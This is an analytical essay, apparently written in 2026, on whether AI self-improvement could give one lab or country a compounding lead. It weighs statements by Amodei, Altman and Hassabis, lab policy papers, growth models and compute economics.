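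So if Amodei held both views that week, a "durable advantage" cannot mean a time lead that grows without limit. It could mean that China stays two years behind. If technology in general sped up as much as he expects biology to, a two-year gap would be like a 20-year gap at the old pace. It could also mean that the leader uses the two years to set international rules for AI. Amodei hoped the United States would negotiate these arrangements "from a place of strength", and he wanted it to spend perhaps six months of the lead making its own systems safe.

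All of this depends on keeping chips out of China. When the American government moved in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, Amodei called the idea "crazy" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

### The case for a lead in the first essay

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, told Amodei that his two essays seemed to be in tension. Amodei replied that they were "part of a single worldview" and pointed out that he had already written about securing the supply chain in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

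In his October 2024 essay, Amodei recommends an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. If this worked, democracies might be able to turn their superiority into "a durable advantage", a phrase he used again three months later. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests".

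Amodei therefore did not change his mind between October and January. In the first essay, the lead lasts because allies join and rivals eventually give up competing. In the second, he added that it may last because AI improves itself.

Schneider asked how Amodei could want AI to help everyone while denying chips to a sixth of humanity. Amodei proposed letting people in China rent American models for drug development or energy production, while blocking requests about weapons. His answer addresses who would benefit from AI, but not whether the limits on intelligence would also prevent a runaway lead. He came closer to addressing that question in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, discussed below.

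### Whether AI research escapes the limits

AI research avoids the slowest steps in medicine, such as waiting for a mouse to age or a patient to recover. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said that a model can "close the loop" in programming by writing code, running it and learning from the result, which it cannot do in biology or hardware. He reported that models had gone from 3% to 50% on typical real-world programming tasks between January and October 2024. He also worried less than he once had about a lack of data. At CFR he explained that the new reasoning models learn partly from their own chains of thought, although so far mostly in mathematics and programming.

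But AI research still needs experiments. Amodei writes that DeepSeek and its American rivals have many more chips than they used to train their best-known models. They use the rest to develop ideas, and sometimes to train larger models that need more than one attempt. This is trial and error on expensive equipment, much like laboratory biology. Faster growth also needs new chips and power stations. Amodei told CFR that the industry probably needed about 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2027, roughly what the United States had added to its grid in 2024.

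Amodei addressed self-improvement directly in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an odd place for such an important question. He thought AI would probably help create more powerful AI, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine" because of decreasing returns to intelligence. This counts against the mechanism he relied on three months later if he meant the effect on AI itself, but not if he meant the effect on the rest of the world. The second reading is somewhat more natural, since he goes on to say that AI "will continue to get smarter quickly" and ends with scientific progress outside AI.

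Scarce chips can also be an argument for a lasting lead, because scarcity slows everyone but slows the side with fewer chips most. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds a step missing from Amodei's essay. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which require compute, so the side with more compute makes more discoveries. As models do more of the research themselves, Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen until the advantage in compute becomes a "durable lead in AI itself".

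This makes the two essays compatible, but it gives self-improvement a smaller role. If both sides' AI systems have more good ideas than they have chips to test them on, extra intelligence adds little. The lead then lasts as long as the advantage in chips but doesn't grow. It would compound only if the leader's better AI also learned more from each experiment. The formal models discussed below deal with how far thinking can replace experiments.

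Even in 2026, Anthropic was hoping for a lead of only 12 to 24 months. A study it cites estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the government tightened its controls. With costs falling fourfold a year, that advantage would amount to a lead of about 21 months. This crude estimate falls within Anthropic's range without assuming any AI self-improvement.

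### Whether military power escapes them

Some military uses of AI need little besides computers. The clearest example is finding flaws in software. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used its Mythos Preview model to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. A government with sole access to such a model could attack other countries' systems while repairing its own. On ChinaTalk, Amodei also mentioned analysing intelligence and controlling swarms of drones. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy new abilities of this kind "in weeks, not years".

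That is plausible for software, but a swarm also needs drones. In their op-ed, Amodei and Pottinger give "designing new weapons or curing diseases" as examples of what AI could do by 2027. As with the cancer drug above, designing a weapon is only the first stage. Engineers have to build and test prototypes, and then manufacturers have to produce the weapon in large numbers. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, an early critique of Amodei's first essay, makes this objection and asks whether the Pentagon would also have to change how it buys weapons. It adds that rivals can often copy the best models quickly, so the lead might be gone before the weapons were ready.

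Amodei could reply that a military only has to be faster than its opponent, which also has to wait for prototypes and factories, whereas cancer does not get easier to cure because other countries are slow. That would be a good answer if the limits were equally tight on both sides, but Amodei himself thinks they are not. He warns that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could still "take a commanding lead on the global stage", partly because of its large industrial base. By the same reasoning, China's factories could make up for some of a two-year American lead, especially in ships, missiles and drones.

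## 2025: Altman and Hassabis on self-improvement, smooth progress and many AGI projects

In February, soon after Amodei raised the possibility of a durable lead in AI, OpenAI's Altman described steady progress with widely shared benefits. His blog post *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) loosely defined AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which makes progress predictable but increasingly expensive. However, he wrote that the price of using AI at a given level falls about tenfold each year. He also thought AI's value to society grows faster than exponentially as its intelligence increases linearly.

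The logarithm makes it hard for a company to pull far ahead of its rivals just by spending more. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one step of intelligence. A lab with ten times its rival's resources is one step ahead, and stays one step ahead as long as both increase their spending at the same rate.

The growing value of each step has the opposite effect. Altman gives no formula, but if a model at step n were worth 2^(n²), models at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be worth 2, 16, 512 and 65,536. A lab that stayed one step ahead of its rival in intelligence would have a model worth 8 times as much as the rival's at first, then 32 times and then 128 times.

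Altman didn't expect AI companies to keep most of that value. He compared AI to the transistor, which spread through the whole economy without people thinking much about transistor companies. He also wrote that the world "will not change all at once; it never does", and that people would mostly spend 2025 as they had 2024. He thought that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 combined. These forecasts are compatible because one covers a year and the other a decade.

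### OpenAI gives up on a sudden AGI

In 2023, OpenAI had called a gradual transition better than a sudden one, and by about March 2025 it was also predicting that the transition would be gradual. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once seen AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI as "just one point" among them.

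This changed OpenAI's view of what a careful developer should do. If AGI arrives all at once, developers can only rehearse for it by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they look, as OpenAI says it did in 2019 when it initially held back its language model GPT-2. Developers who expect a series of systems instead can release each one and use what they learn to make the next one safe.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history, arguing that OpenAI was already following the gradual approach when it released GPT-2 in stages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Fortune (2025) reports that he also thought the new post inclined OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right about GPT-2, OpenAI's release practice changed less than its forecast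 did.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, made a different criticism. Its signed opinion piece, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, accuses OpenAI of "doublespeak" for describing the transition as gradual and manageable while also expecting it to transform the world within a few years. This slightly overstates OpenAI's position, since the company expected AGI's transformative impact only to *start* within a few years. OpenAI also thought the world after AGI would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, but gave no date for that.

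MIRI's other objection is stronger. Forecasters usually call progress continuous if it follows the trend in past data, but even a perfectly predictable trend can be too fast to manage. OpenAI's method depends on having enough time to learn from one system before the next arrives, and smooth progress does not guarantee that.

OpenAI also warned that access to AGI would "determine economic success", so authoritarian countries might pull ahead if they used it more effectively. OpenAI expected gradual development but still worried about a large lead, which would come from how well countries used AI rather than from AI improving itself.

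### *The Gentle Singularity*

In his June essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) described both runaway research and smooth progress. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast that people cannot foresee what comes next. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", but his claims about it concern different questions.

| Altman's claim | Question it answers | Kind of claim |
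|---|---|---|
| AI might do a decade of research in a year or a month | How fast capability grows | Conditional |
| Current tools are a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" | How fast capability grows | Description of the present |
| Progress is "one smooth curve" | How fast capability grows | Forecast |
| People in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes | How fast the world changes | Forecast |
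| Whole classes of jobs will disappear | How fast the world changes | Forecast |
| Superintelligence should not be too concentrated in one company or country | How far ahead the leader is, and how many developers there are | Preference |

Altman raises the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year, a tenfold speed-up, or in a month, a 120-fold speed-up, but he introduces both with "if". The current gains he cites are much smaller, with scientists saying that AI makes them two or three times as productive. He calls today's self-improvement "larval" because people use the tools to build better AI, whereas a fully autonomous system would rewrite its own code.

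He also expected other feedback loops. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres. Once people have built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots might mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots and chips. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei treats slow hardware as a constraint on AI, whereas Altman hoped AI would eventually remove that constraint, although making the first million robots would still take time.

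Altman's smooth curve is hardest to reconcile with his claim about research. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true of any exponential, but an exponential also has a fixed doubling time. If AI capability now doubles once a year, ten years of progress in a month would mean a doubling about every three days. The curve could still bend upwards smoothly, but it would no longer be the steady exponential he describes. Since he mentions such fast research only as an "if", this is at most a mild contradiction.

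His claim about ordinary life is narrower than it sounds. He says the 2030s may not be wildly different "in the most important ways", but probably will be in other very important ways. People could still love their families and swim in lakes at almost any rate of technological change. He also expects people to adapt to nearly anything, as they did to new jobs after the Industrial Revolution. But that took generations, so it is weak evidence about how people would cope with a decade of research every month.

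Altman recommends making superintelligence cheap and widely available once developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to reliably do what people want. He does not predict how many companies will reach superintelligence or how far ahead the leader will be. One company could make it widely available by selling access to everyone. OpenAI later compared future access to AI with electricity and clean water, which many households buy from a single local supplier.

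Very fast research would also make it harder to avoid concentration. If a lab reaches the 120-fold pace one month before its rivals, then by the time they reach it, the leader has done further research that would have taken ten years at the old rate. The resulting gap in capability could be enormous.

### Dates for an automated researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI set dates for part of this process. In a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Altman said the company's internal goals were to have "an automated AI research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI "may totally fail".

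The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the intern would significantly speed up human researchers, while the later system would run research projects by itself. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the intern goal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

Altman preferred these targets to a date for AGI, a term he called "hugely overloaded". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying that AGI would be a "process over a number of years", which fits OpenAI's earlier claim about a series of systems. But OpenAI was also aiming to build an automated researcher, the kind of AI most likely to make AGI arrive suddenly, because it could make a series of small steps go much faster.

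OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published a week or so later, says that current systems seem "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". It doesn't explain how OpenAI measures this. If the figure meant that AI could do 80% of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to five times until AI could do some of the rest. OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones from 2028.

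It nevertheless predicted that day-to-day life would "feel surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia. Its example was the Turing test, a test of whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation. People had discussed this milestone for decades, but the world changed little when AI passed it. This is good evidence that a large gain in capability can have a small immediate effect, but it is less clear that the same would be true of AI that can do research, because research produces further technology.

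OpenAI described two schools of thought about what comes next. In one, AI spreads like the printing press or the internet and gives society time to adapt. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI used the first to argue for little additional regulation of AI with roughly today's capabilities, and the second to argue for close cooperation between governments on self-improving AI. It also suggested that the whole field might need to slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. These positions are consistent if the first applies to today's systems and the second to their successors, but OpenAI did not specify when the second would begin to apply.

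### Hassabis on a slight lead and a chasm

Hassabis discussed runaway leads more directly than Altman did. In WIRED's June interview *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025), Steven Levy told him that, according to Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, a country that gets AGI ten minutes before its rival can never be caught. Hassabis replied that this was "an unknown".

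He said that in a "hard takeoff scenario", AGI systems might write improved versions of themselves extremely fast, so a "slight lead" of perhaps a few days "could suddenly become a chasm". But if self-improvement did not accelerate that way, he added, arriving at around the same time "would not make much difference".

A lead of a few days can matter that much only if capability grows very quickly. A lab three days ahead is only about 1% more capable than its follower if capability doubles every six months, but eight times as capable if it doubles every day. Hassabis did not say how likely either case was.

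He did guess that the transition to AGI would be "more of an incremental shift" than a sudden step. Factories, robots and other physical things would take time to change, he said, so the full effects might take "another decade plus". That is a reason to expect slow diffusion, but it doesn't count against a hard takeoff inside a lab. In early 2024 he had also expected AGI itself to arrive gradually, because computing power, methods and data were all scaling up, according to AI Business' *Google DeepMind CEO on AGI, OpenAI and Beyond*.

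At Google's developer conference in May 2025, the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. DeepMind had just announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs better algorithms and can improve how language models train. Hassabis answered, "No, not an uncontrolled one," according to a transcript by The Singju Post. He agreed that a self-improvement loop could accelerate progress further.

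He cited AlphaZero as a precedent. It started from random play and learned chess or Go in less than 24 hours by playing against itself. But he pointed out that games are limited and well described, while the real world is much messier. AlphaZero also shows how briefly a chasm might last. If a second copy started training a day after the first, it would be a novice when the first was already an expert, but within a day it would be an expert too.

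Hassabis sounded somewhat more urgent in 2026. In January, he called talk of the singularity "very premature" and thought AI would take "a lot longer" to displace jobs than the five years Amodei had predicted, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). By May, a Semafor headline had him placing the world at the "foothills of the singularity". That month he also called AI agents a "practice run" for AGI, which he still broadly expected around 2030 but thought might come in 2029, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In June 2025 he had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years, so his forecast had moved to the early end of that range.

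He has also described AGI as "10 times the Industrial Revolution at 10 times the speed", in an interview transcribed by Versolexis. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, this implies roughly a decade of enormous change. That fits his earlier "decade plus" quite well, and shows that a gradual forecast may not be very reassuring.

### What Google's leaders meant by many AGIs

At the May 2025 conference, Kantrowitz also asked whether one company would reach AGI and win, or whether Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and China might all have it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said he supposed someone would get there first, but he could imagine "multiple entities" following. He called AI competition "a constant leapfrog", in which one company's advance inspires others to match it.

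Hassabis claimed much less. He said that "there probably will be some organizations that get there first". The plural suggests he expected more than one developer near the front, but he did not predict how many would follow or how quickly.

He was more interested in what the first systems would be like. He thought developers who built them safely could use them to "shard off many systems that have safe architectures", including personal AGIs. That would mean many AGI systems but not necessarily many AGI developers, since all the systems might descend from a few originals. It would also give the first developers lasting influence even if others soon caught up.

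DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear in a group of AI agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs. The agents might come from many companies or from one. The researchers call this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis" and ask safety researchers to take it seriously, but they don't claim that it is the most likely outcome.

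Even so, Google's Brin told the same audience that "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI".

### DeepMind's two assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), a technical plan, is DeepMind's most careful treatment of smooth and runaway progress. It assumes that AI might speed up its own development and that progress will be approximately continuous. Its authors include Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief scientist, but not Hassabis.

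To assess acceleration, they use a growth model in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the input to research:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

β measures how much harder discoveries get as software improves, λ measures how much extra input helps, and θ sets the overall speed. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, I rises in proportion to A, because better software gets more research out of each chip. The ratio λ/β is the r that Chan and colleagues use, and progress again fades if it is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1.

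Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for r in computer chess, where the data are best. In four other areas, including computer vision, the median estimates are above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. If β is 1, an r of 0.83 means that software ten times better than today's would improve at about 68% of today's rate. With an r of 1.2, it would improve at about 1.6 times today's rate, so a fairly small difference in r determines whether progress slows or keeps accelerating.

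The model leaves out experiments, which biases its growth estimate upward, and the arrival of new chips, which biases it downward. Experts are also divided. One economist cited in the plan thinks very rapid economic growth is at least a century away. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The plan concludes only that acceleration is plausible enough to prepare for.

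The continuity assumption is that general capability rises fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, though not necessarily over time. Shah and colleagues see a "significant chance" that automating AI research would cause a large jump in capability in a short time. They think this would be consistent with their assumption because research effort would have jumped too.

For example, suppose capability rises by one level each time total research effort grows tenfold. Human researchers might need five years for a tenfold increase, and automated researchers might need a month. Both would follow the same line on a graph of capability against effort, but on a graph of capability against time, the line for automated researchers would rise almost vertically.

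The authors give several reasons to expect continuity in this sense. When thousands of researchers work on many parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part rarely transforms the whole. If the parts depend on one another, the unsolved ones become bottlenecks. If they can replace one another, surprises tend to average out. A broad search through the history of technology found several jumps equivalent to more than a century of earlier progress, but they were rare.

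Language models have mostly behaved this way too. In one study, researchers predicted a larger model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. Individual abilities are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where accuracy jumped from chance to more than 90%. In their two examples, training compute had increased about tenfold, so models of intermediate size might have shown a smoother rise.

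This is good evidence about scaling under human direction but weaker evidence about automated research, which might find entirely new methods. The authors concede that a large enough change in method could break the assumption. They also worry that someone outside a lab might discover a technique that suddenly improves models already on sale.

Their safety plan faces the problem MIRI raised against OpenAI, but they address it openly. If progress becomes too fast for people to test each system in time, AI will have to do more of the safety research. That might let testing keep up with capability, provided people can trust the AI doing the tests.

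Continuity of this kind doesn't limit how large a lead can get. Two labs could be on the same curve of capability against effort, but one could move along it much faster because its better AI supplies more of the effort.

### Several finishers and a runaway leader

The number of AGI projects in 2025 is weak evidence about the number of AGIs in 2035, because many projects could start but few finish. A lab that automated research first might pull so far ahead that its rivals ran out of money, or a government might stop them.

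Many projects could also reach AGI close together while the leader was still far ahead in capability. Suppose three companies reach AGI at three-month intervals and then improve along the same path. If capability doubles every year, the first company's AI is about 1.2 times as capable as the second's and 1.4 times as capable as the third's. If capability doubles every month, those ratios are 8 and 64.

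Brin's description of companies leapfrogging one another is harder to reconcile with a compounding lead, because a company can't keep extending its lead if rivals keep overtaking it. But his evidence comes from a period when people directed the research and companies quickly released their advances. A lab that kept its best research AI to itself would give rivals less to copy, although knowing that an advance was possible might still help them.

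In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), an April interview for TIME, Hassabis thought AI that could contribute meaningfully to AI research was "a few years away" and would come before AGI. He put AGI five to ten years away, partly because he defines it very strictly. His test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had.

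By that definition, a lab's lead might start to compound years before anyone has AGI. Three companies could all pass Hassabis's test by 2035 and still have been far apart for most of the time until then. A prediction that several labs will automate AI research within a few months of each other would be a much better reason to expect a close race, but neither Altman nor Hassabis made one in these 2025 statements.

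## January and February 2026: Amodei's attempt to fit the claims together

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei estimated when AI might start building its own successors. In a February interview with Patel, he estimated how much AI was already speeding up research. Patel asked why no lab had pulled away from the others if better AI helps its owner build even better AI. In his replies, Amodei tried to reconcile a compounding lead with a forecast of gradual change.

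### A loop that might close within two years

In the essay, Amodei describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities. He thinks progress will probably be faster than this trend suggests, because AI writes much of Anthropic's code and is "already substantially accelerating" work on the next models. He writes that this feedback loop might be only one to two years from one generation of AI building the next by itself, which is what Anthropic means by RSI.

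Amodei asks the reader to imagine his country of geniuses appearing around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who think ten times as fast as anyone else. He writes that if one country's military controlled them and no other country had an equivalent, the result would resemble "a war between humans and mice".

Amodei raises the possibility of a runaway lead when he answers the objection that countries might protect themselves with their own drones and better cyberdefence. He replies that these defences would work only with comparably powerful AI, so safety would depend on a balance of power in AI, which self-improvement could upset. He sees "a risk of a runaway advantage", in which the leader may be able to increase its lead, and he concludes that an authoritarian country must not reach the self-improvement loop first. In January 2025 he had written only that a temporary lead might become durable,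 not that it might grow.

Amodei also lists AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, though he ranks them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that companies have the models and the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

He did not seem to expect a single company to take the whole market. In a footnote, he values all labour at about $60 trillion a year and calculates that a company could earn $3 trillion by supplying labour at a fifth of the human price with a quarter of the market. That share leaves room for about four such companies. He also argues that one company stopping would achieve little, because others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast". This fits a close race up to the point where the loop closes, but it is harder to reconcile with what the essay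 predicts afterwards, because a self-reinforcing loop might widen a lead of a few months.

### A snowball worth 20%

Patel objected that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were "just shifting around the podium every few months". He asked why the lab with the best coding model did not keep its lead if such models brought enormous gains. He also cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive.

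Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, because commercial pressure left no time for tools that only felt useful. He added that Anthropic would hardly bother to keep competitors away from its models if those models slowed people down. This is good evidence that Anthropic believes in the gains, but not evidence of their size.

Amodei explained that the leading labs kept changing places because the gains from coding models had been too small to matter. He estimated that these models sped up research by 15% to 20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. He expected this "snowball" to grow, through something like 10%, 20%, 25% and 40%, as labs removed the bottlenecks that Amdahl's law describes. He called the process a "soft takeoff" of smooth but fairly steep exponentials.

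A lab with a 20% speed-up from AI makes as much progress in a year as it would in 14.4 months without AI. How much it gains on a rival depends on the rival's AI tools.

| Rival's research speed-up | Rival's progress in a year | What a lab at 20% gains on it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 2.4 months |
| 5% | 12.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 15% | 13.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 20% | 14.4 months | Nothing |

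The last row matters because several companies sell good coding models, as Amodei pointed out, and a rival gets the same help whether it builds its own or pays to use another company's.

Even the gains in the first row had barely begun to build up by February 2026. If the speed-up rose steadily from 5% to 20% over the previous six months, it averaged 12.5%. The leader would have gained about three weeks on a lab with no AI help, and two weeks on a lab stuck at 5%. When labs release major models every few months, release timing could easily hide a lead that small. Amodei's reply therefore works, because labs could keep trading places even if the snowball was real. For the same reason, we can infer very little from those changes in position about how large the snowball will become.

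His two estimates do not show how quickly the speed-up will grow either. Suppose it was 5% in August 2025 and 15% in February 2026. If it gains another ten percentage points every six months, it will reach 45% by August 2027, and the lab will gain 5.4 months a year on an unaided rival. If it instead triples every six months, it will reach 405%, and the lab will gain about four years every year. Either path could be called smooth. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, which points towards the steeper path.

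A growing speedup need not lengthen the leader's lead in time. Suppose the leader starts with a 5% speedup and then spends six months at each of Amodei's four levels, while a rival follows the same path six months behind. The gap grows from 6.3 to 8.4 months of progress at the old pace, but the rival still needs six months to reach the leader's current level.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the 15% to 20% estimate too low. Its author reports working more than 500% faster with AI and notes that Amodei had no incentive to give such a small number. But the two figures measure different things. If AI made a fifth of a lab's work six times as fast (a 500% speed-up) and left the rest unchanged, the lab as a whole would be 20% faster.

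### A second exponential for the economy

Amodei now proposed "one fast exponential" for what models can do and another, following behind it, for the spread of their use. As in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he rejected both the idea that AI would transform the world almost at once and that it would take forever.

His main evidence for the second was Anthropic's revenue, which rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Customers were adopting AI unusually fast, but not instantly. Individual developers and startups started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, many months before large companies did. A large company needs approval from its lawyers and security staff, and its leaders have to justify the cost and plan how to introduce the tool to perhaps 3,000 developers.

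Patel thought people used diffusion as an excuse for models that were not yet good enough. He argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a person, because it can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can copy a model it has already vetted. Yet companies pay people more than $50 trillion a year. Amodei agreed AI had not reached AGI, but he thought even a country of geniuses would not be an "infinitely compelling product".

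Amodei was much surer that a "country of geniuses" would arrive than when it would. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and roughly even odds of arriving within one to three. He thought AI companies' revenue would probably reach trillions of dollars a year before 2030. In his slow scenario, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later.

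Amodei's account explains how AI could advance very quickly while most workplaces change more slowly, but not why labs would stay close together. A lab can use its own model as soon as it works, without waiting for another company's legal department to approve it, so slow diffusion does little to hold back a compounding lead. It mainly affects the lead by limiting the customer revenue that pays for chips.

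### Why Amodei would not buy $1 trillion of compute a year

Patel asked why, if a country of geniuses was so close, Anthropic was not buying as much compute as it could. Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's caution with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the largest cloud companies were committing to spend.

Amodei answered that a lab has to order compute one or two years before it knows how much it can sell. Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A lab that trusted this trend could commit to $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. But if its revenue came to $800 billion, it would be $200 billion short each year, and Amodei said no hedge on earth could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a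 year instead, it would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027, leaving the lab $750 billion short.

A lab that buys too little compute loses some sales and some research, while one that buys far too much may go bankrupt. Amodei therefore chose an amount that would cover strong growth but not the full tenfold rate. The LessWrong commentary points out that a lab could avoid bankruptcy by reselling its spare compute at the price it paid. That would help if only one lab had overestimated its sales, but if customers everywhere were adopting AI more slowly than expected, many labs would be trying to sell at once, probably at a loss.

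Patel replied that a lab with a country of geniuses would not need to wait for customers, because the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel said. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain but thought it did not justify the risk of bankruptcy.

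He expected the gain to be modest because, like Altman, he thinks the returns to training are log-linear. If ten times the compute adds one step of ability, spending $1 trillion instead of $300 billion adds about half a step. Raising the share of a lab's compute that goes to training from 50% to 70% adds only about 0.15 of a step. Patel answered that even after diminishing returns, another genius could be worth a great deal.

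Patel's objection is stronger if leads compound. A half-step lead might be a modest advantage in an ordinary market, but it could decide who stays ahead in a self-reinforcing race. If a lab expected the first to automate AI development to become uncatchable, it would have good reason to take larger risks, because it could also lose the race by being cautious. Amodei's choice suggests that he thought Anthropic could survive having somewhat less compute than a rival. It doesn't show that he disbelieved in runaway leads, since he was unsure when one would begin, and overspending on compute could bankrupt Anthropic before then.

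Selling AI can also slow a leading lab's research. In Amodei's simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half to train models. It earns $150 billion from customers, for a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, the lab earns more but has fewer chips for research. If demand is lower, it loses money but can train stronger models. So commercial success can temporarily slow a runaway lead, although it later pays for more chips.

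Anthropic scrambled to find computing capacity after demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork exceeded its expectations, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts annualised revenue slightly ahead of the tenfold trend, which Amodei had guessed would slow during the year. By November, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of commitments, mostly for compute.

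Anthropic's compute commitments are more cautious than they sound. About half fall due by the end of 2030, averaging roughly $106 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the bill for the year from October 2026 at $70.7 billion, which is less than Anthropic was already earning. Amodei had underestimated demand, a risk he had chosen to take.

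### A market of three or four firms

Amodei gave an economic reason for expecting three or four AI companies rather than one. He argued that monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, in which each new user makes a service more valuable to the others. AI, like cloud computing, instead has high entry costs. A newcomer might need $100 billion and rare expertise, and its entry would reduce the profits it hoped to share.

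He compared the result to a Cournot equilibrium, an economic model in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and prices stay above costs. In the simplest version, with identical firms and a straight-line demand curve,

price − cost = (highest price any buyer would pay − cost) / (number of firms + 1).

A monopolist keeps half of that gap as its margin on each unit, while each of three competing firms keeps a quarter. Amodei expected margins to hold up better in AI than in cloud computing because Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things.

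The model explains how three firms could all make money, but it assumes the number of firms. High entry costs explain why a fourth or fifth might stay out, but not why the second and third would keep up with the first. The LessWrong commentary describes Amodei's forecast as a bet against "win-more or runaway effects". Cloud computing is a poor comparison because a cloud company's servers do not design better servers. Differences between AI models would not protect a weaker lab for long either, if the leader became better at everything.

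The market Amodei described would also come at a later stage of AI development. When Patel pointed out that the three leading labs were losing money, Amodei explained that each model could be profitable while the company was not. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and earns $4 billion, but the company is spending $10 billion on the next one. Profits become steadier once training budgets level off. He thought these budgets would have to level off, because compute was growing threefold a year and he expected even an AI-driven economy to grow by only 10% to 20%.

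Before then, rising training costs could price out some competitors. The chip analyst Dylan Patel told the podcaster Patel (no relation) in August 2026 that two labs would soon control most of the world's compute. Three or four companies could still sell AI in that case, but perhaps fewer would be at the frontier.

Amodei thought that if AI could build AI, the ability might spread through the whole economy until "there's no moat around anything at all", meaning that no company had a lasting advantage. In the January essay, the same ability could give the leader a runaway advantage. Both could happen in turn, if the first lab pulled away and its methods spread later. He put AI building AI one to two years away and the loss of every moat "far post" the country of geniuses, but he did not explain what would keep three or four firms close together in between.

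### Critical thresholds between countries

Near the end of the interview, Patel asked why the United States and China should not both have a country of geniuses. Amodei expected AI to keep improving smoothly but thought there would be "certain distinguished points on the exponential" that companies, individuals and countries would reach at different times.

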